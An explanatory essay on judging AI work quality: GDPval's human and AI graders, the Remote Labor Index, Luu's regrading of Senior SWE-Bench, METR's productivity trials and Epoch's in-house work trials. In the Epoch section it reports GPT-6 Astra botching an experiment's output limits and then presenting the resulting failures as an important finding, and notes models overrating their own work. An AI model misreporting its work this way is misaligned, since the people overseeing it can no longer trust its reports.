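Most jobs have no equivalent of timing the code, so someone has to judge the work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience, whom OpenAI chose partly by video interview, built the tasks from their own work. The average task takes an expert seven hours. For 220 of the tasks, other members of the same occupation compared unlabelled work by models and human experts.

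Two blind graders agreed in 71% of comparisons, which is about as often as ordinary supervisors agree. Two supervisors whose ratings correlate .65 would put a pair of employees in the same order about 72% of the time. The graders may have had a harder choice, since the two pieces of work were often close in quality.

This disagreement affects GDPval much less than it affects a performance review, because GDPval averages so many judgements. Each model attempted every task three times and three people graded each attempt, giving 1,980 comparisons per model. If the disagreements were random, the model's average would typically be off by about one percentage point. The real uncertainty is somewhat larger, up to about three points, because a model that suits a task tends to win most of its nine comparisons on that task.

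If most professionals give attractive slides too much credit, averaging the grades of more professionals won't correct the error. Such a bias could affect the comparison between models, because Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on the look of documents and slides, and GPT-5 on accuracy. The blinding was also imperfect, because models have recognisable styles and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

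Of the seven models in the paper, Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest, with work at least as good as the expert's in 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI later reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 and 83.0% for GPT-5.4, which came out in March 2026. OpenAI gave no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra, according to an October 2026 EconoTimes article. These percentages count ties in the model's favour, so a model exactly as good as the experts would score above 50% (55% if one comparison in ten were a tie).

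The tasks also leave out much of what makes office work difficult. The model gets all the context in the request, never has to ask a colleague anything and doesn't need the company's own software. When Patwardhan and colleagues supplied less context, the models did worse. Prompting GPT-5 to check its work and layout raised its win rate by five percentage points. EconoTimes reports a larger difference on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3, where GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one piece of software connecting it to the test and 99.9% with another.

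AI has done much worse on the Remote Labor Index than on GDPval, although both benchmarks compare it with paid professionals. The Remote Labor Index contains 240 real freelance projects worth a combined $144,000, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Human evaluators decide whether a client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025, the best agent met this standard on 2.5% of the projects, whereas the best model in the GDPval paper had matched experts in almost half of the comparisons. By July 2026, Import AI (2026) reported 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 16.1% for Claude Fable 5.

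Much of the gap probably comes from the choice of work. The freelance projects include architecture, animation and audio, which produce files that may be hard for a model to inspect. A benchmark with more spreadsheet work and less 3D modeling would have given a higher percentage, so neither percentage measures the share of human work that AI can do.

### When an AI does the grading

Experts are expensive, so many benchmarks use an AI to grade instead. GDPval's automated grader agreed with human experts 66% of the time, five percentage points less often than the experts agreed with each other. RAND found that in several cases an AI grader using a single rubric (a list of scoring criteria) was at least as accurate as non-expert human graders.

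An AI grader can also give different verdicts on the same work. *Exercises in benchmarking and evals, part 7* (Luu, 2026) examined Senior SWE-Bench, which tests whether models can write code that an experienced programmer would consider tasteful. A solution has to score above a cutoff on the AI grader's rubric and be less than twice as long as a reference solution. Luu had a coding agent use the same grader to regrade two models' published solutions ten times. The new verdict on taste differed from the official one 23% of the time.

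If a quarter of all solutions pass, a 23% disagreement rate corresponds to a correlation of only about .39 between one grading and the next. That is better than chance, since two graders who each passed a quarter at random would disagree 37.5% of the time. Unlike two human supervisors, who may have seen different parts of an employee's work, the grader was given the same code each time.

Most of the inconsistency came from the rubric's question about the code's taste relative to the reference solution, which called for more of an overall impression than the other questions. Verdicts on taste changed 32% of the time, compared with 3% for verdicts on whether the code did what the task required and 5% for verdicts on whether it followed the project's usual practices.

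Repeating the grading and taking the most common verdict would remove much of this noise, but it would not settle which grader to use. When Luu used a different AI model as the grader, the number of passing solutions fell by more than half for both models being tested. Luu did not claim to know which grader was right.

Fixed rules can produce odd results too. In one task, the reference solution changed a single line. Claude Opus 4.7 made what looked to Luu like exactly the same change, but failed for being too long because it spread the change over several lines for readability. The benchmark also ran each model only once per task, yet people shared its leaderboard as proof that one model was better than another, based on scores such as 25.0% and 24.4%.

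### Work that software can check

Grading matters least where a computer can verify the result. OpenAI's AI produced a proof about Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics. OpenAI has not released the 1,147-page written version, but physicists appointed by the company affirmed the computer-checked version in November 2026, as Linford (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work*. That version is in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step of a proof. Readers only have to judge whether the statement such a proof establishes is the one they wanted, even if they don't find the proof convincing or have never heard of the model that wrote it.

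Calculations with a definite answer come close to this standard if the answer key is right. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. The model got 49 right, at an average cost of under $3 each. Several of these answers were marked wrong at first, but the model had found errors in the human solutions.

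A less careful team would have marked the model wrong where it was right and the answer key was wrong. Correcting the key this way also tends to favour the model, because people have a reason to recheck the key when the model disagrees with it. If the model and the key share a mistake, the answer counts as correct and nobody looks again. That probably didn't happen often here, since two wrong calculations seldom arrive at the same result.

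An exact check can still miss part of what people want. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, asked programmers who maintain open-source software to review AI-written code that had passed a benchmark's automated tests (*Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, 2026). They would have rejected about half of it, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their decisions. The code came from models of 2024 and 2025, and newer models may do better. But the tests measured only whether the code worked, while the maintainers also had to consider looking after it later.

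Researchers can sometimes measure a result exactly even when the task is open-ended. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which AI agents had to invent a new way of training AI models and were scored on how much it improved performance. The best attempt achieved 15% of the gain from a method that human researchers had recently published, even though the experiments used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. This is a demanding comparison, because the human method was successful enough to publish, and most ideas that human researchers try would presumably do badly against it too.

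Other open-ended work has no such number. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared AI models' work with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to choose better research questions. It can take years to find out whether a research question was good, and experts may never agree. In the meantime, a benchmark for choosing questions has to rely on someone's opinion, so it has the same problem as supervisors' ratings.

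### Trials on one organisation's own work

Anson Ho, of the research group Epoch AI, thought GDPval had failed as an early sign of automation, because models soon matched its human experts while AI's economic effects remained small. For *How close is AI to taking my job?* (Epoch AI, February 2026), Ho gave AI agents three tasks from his own job. He spent 30 to 60 minutes on each and asked whether he would use the result.

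| Task | Result | Ho's forecast of success by end of 2026 | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild an interactive website for an economic model | The site worked, but many predictions were wrong and features were missing | 10% | Late 2027 |
| Write an article from supplied data | After two rounds of comments, Ho would still rather have rewritten it | 5% | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Copy a finished article to two websites | One agent copied the main text to one site but made up the footnotes | 10% | Mid-2028 |

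The agents did worst on the last task, which takes Ho about two hours of tedious clicking. An employer would be unlikely to test whether an applicant can copy and paste.

This trial was informal in most respects, since one person chose the tasks, judged the results and knew that an AI had produced them. But the tasks were real, and Ho wrote down dated forecasts, which most people who try out a model never do. Anyone can repeat the tasks later and check whether he was too pessimistic.

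Epoch then turned the idea into a more formal test. In October, it gave six models 11 tasks, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model received about as much context as a new employee would, along with its own workspace and Google account. It got one attempt at each task, without human help.

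*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the requirements that Epoch would set for an employee. The researchers count this as failure because an employee who handed in any of this work would have had to revise it. If a task has ten requirements and a model meets each of them 65% of the time, independently of the rest, it will meet all ten about once in 75 attempts. Even at 82% per requirement, it will do so about one time in seven.

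A quick reading would miss some of the mistakes. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on the length of other models' output so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. A manager who read the report without checking the set-up might have been impressed.

The failures also look more complete than they were, because Epoch had removed a basic chart-making task that Fable 5.1 could do acceptably most of the time, a step Epoch now partly automates. Removing solved tasks helps show what models still can't do, but the average score on the remaining tasks then understates how much of the job models can do. If Epoch keeps doing this, its scores could stay flat for years while models take over more of the work.

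In November, Epoch published *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), which tested six newer models. None met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models reached the level of a contractor in analysing a data centre. Hand grading gave Claude Fable 5.2 an average of 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings.

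The models also rated their own output above better work by people. AI graders used in benchmarks may likewise favour work that resembles their own, and companies shouldn't treat a model's high rating of its own work as evidence of quality.

These trials come closer to a validity study than GDPval does, because they use an organisation's own tasks, files and standards. But eleven tasks from one research group can't represent office work in general. The people who set the standard also do these jobs themselves, so they know best what good work looks like there, but they may reject an approach that another organisation would accept.

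### Whether users can tell how much AI helps

People who use AI in their work can misjudge how much it helps them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers supplied 246 real tasks from software projects they knew well, and were randomly allowed or forbidden to use AI on each one. They expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

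These programmers did each task either with AI or without it, so they never found out how long it would have taken the other way. Employers have the same problem, since they never see how rejected applicants would have done. Some of the programmers may also have mistaken less effort for less time, because waiting for an AI to write code is less tiring than writing it.

The 19% slowdown is now out of date. It was measured with early-2025 tools, among people who knew their projects so well that an AI had little to add. The gap between how fast they felt they worked and how fast they actually worked may last longer, because it depends on people's judgement rather than the quality of the tools, though the evidence for it comes from only 16 people.

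METR repeated the experiment with newer tools and described the results in *We are changing our developer productivity experiment design* (2026). Programmers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less. Both estimates were too uncertain to rule out a small slowdown. METR thought the estimated time savings were probably too low, because 30% to 50% of the programmers said they had left some tasks out of the experiment that they didn't want to do without AI. If AI helps most with those tasks, the experiment could no longer measure AI's main benefit.

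This is range restriction again, but of tasks instead of job applicants. The people who had once overestimated how much AI helped them may by then have been right to insist on having it, but this was hard to prove because they refused to work without it.

METR's other main measure, the time horizon, doesn't rely on users' impressions. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that time horizons on its tasks, most of which involve software, are doubling about every 3.6 months. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with answers that software can check. Ho had expected time horizons of about a day by the end of the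 year.

METR found that models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested on coding and optimisation tasks, and that they are also improving on tasks that are hard to score. As models improve, each measurement takes more human work. To establish that a task takes 27 hours, a skilled person has to spend 27 hours on it, and a reliable estimate needs many such tasks.

A long time horizon is also easy to misread. A model with a 27-hour time horizon fails half of its 27-hour tasks, and an employer may need to spend hours finding out which ones. Checking is quick when a program can do it, but properly checking a market analysis or a legal strategy might take nearly as long as doing the work.

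### Benchmark scores and usefulness across models

The closest thing to a validity study across models is the economist Ali Merali's *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2024). Merali gave 300 professional translators either no AI or one of 13 language models trained with different amounts of computing power. For every tenfold increase in computing power, translators finished about 12% sooner and their work received grades 0.18 standard deviations higher.

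Merali's study compared models by computing power, not benchmark scores, but the two generally rise together across models as different as these. The study is good evidence that general progress in AI made these workers more productive. It is a poor guide to choosing between this year's leading models, because they differ much less from one another than the models it tested (range restriction). It also covers only one occupation, and its models are now old.

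Epoch's work trials allow a rough comparison with benchmarks, because Epoch also combines many benchmark results into a single index. In October, GPT-6 Astra scored 169 on the index and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 166, but they did equally well on Epoch's work. In November, their successors were roughly level on the index but 17 percentage points apart on the work. The index did not predict which leading model would be more useful in either case, though it may still separate strong models from weak ones. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, trailed the leaders on Epoch's cybersecurity benchmarks and struggled even with the well-defined tasks in its October trial.

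Six models are far too few to estimate this reliably. If index scores and work scores correlated .50 across six models, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −.52 to .93, so the benchmark could be almost anything from misleading to excellent. That interval is also valid only if the models are independent, and several come from the same company.

Different tests of work also rank different models first. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, used 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and law. They ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first, nine days after Epoch had put it well behind Fable 5.2, but found it bad at software engineering. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, found similarly uneven results for an earlier version. An average across fields can therefore favour either GPT-6.2 Astra or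 Fable 5.2, depending on how many coding tasks it includes.

The scoring method may also matter. Agents' Last Exam turns real projects from 55 occupations into objectively graded tasks, and its developers advertise that it needs no human judges. *AI #172*, an issue of an AI newsletter, places Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 in the same group of leading models on this test. On the Remote Labor Index, where people judge the work, Fable 5 succeeded more than twice as often as GPT-5.5. The two tests use different projects, so the difference in results doesn't prove that human judges see something that objective grading misses. Testing that would require grading the same work both ways.

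A clear winner on a benchmark can be the wrong choice for a particular user. Luu looked at a coding benchmark with 113 tasks, on which GPT-5.5 beat Claude Opus 4.8 by 57 tasks to 22, with 34 ties. Two equally good models would almost never differ this much by luck. But only four of the 79 tasks on which they differed were in a programming language that Luu often uses AI for, and just one of those four vaguely resembled anything Luu had done in the past year.

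Reviews of benchmarks also give reason for caution. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) examined the benchmarks GDPval, Remote Labor Index and APEX-Agents. They expect AI that scores higher on all three to be more useful in practice, but they don't think high scores would mean that AI can do whole jobs, because the tasks are too well defined and self-contained. Epoch reviewed eight other benchmarks in October. It verified one, found three flawed and could not judge the other four because their developers had not published enough information.
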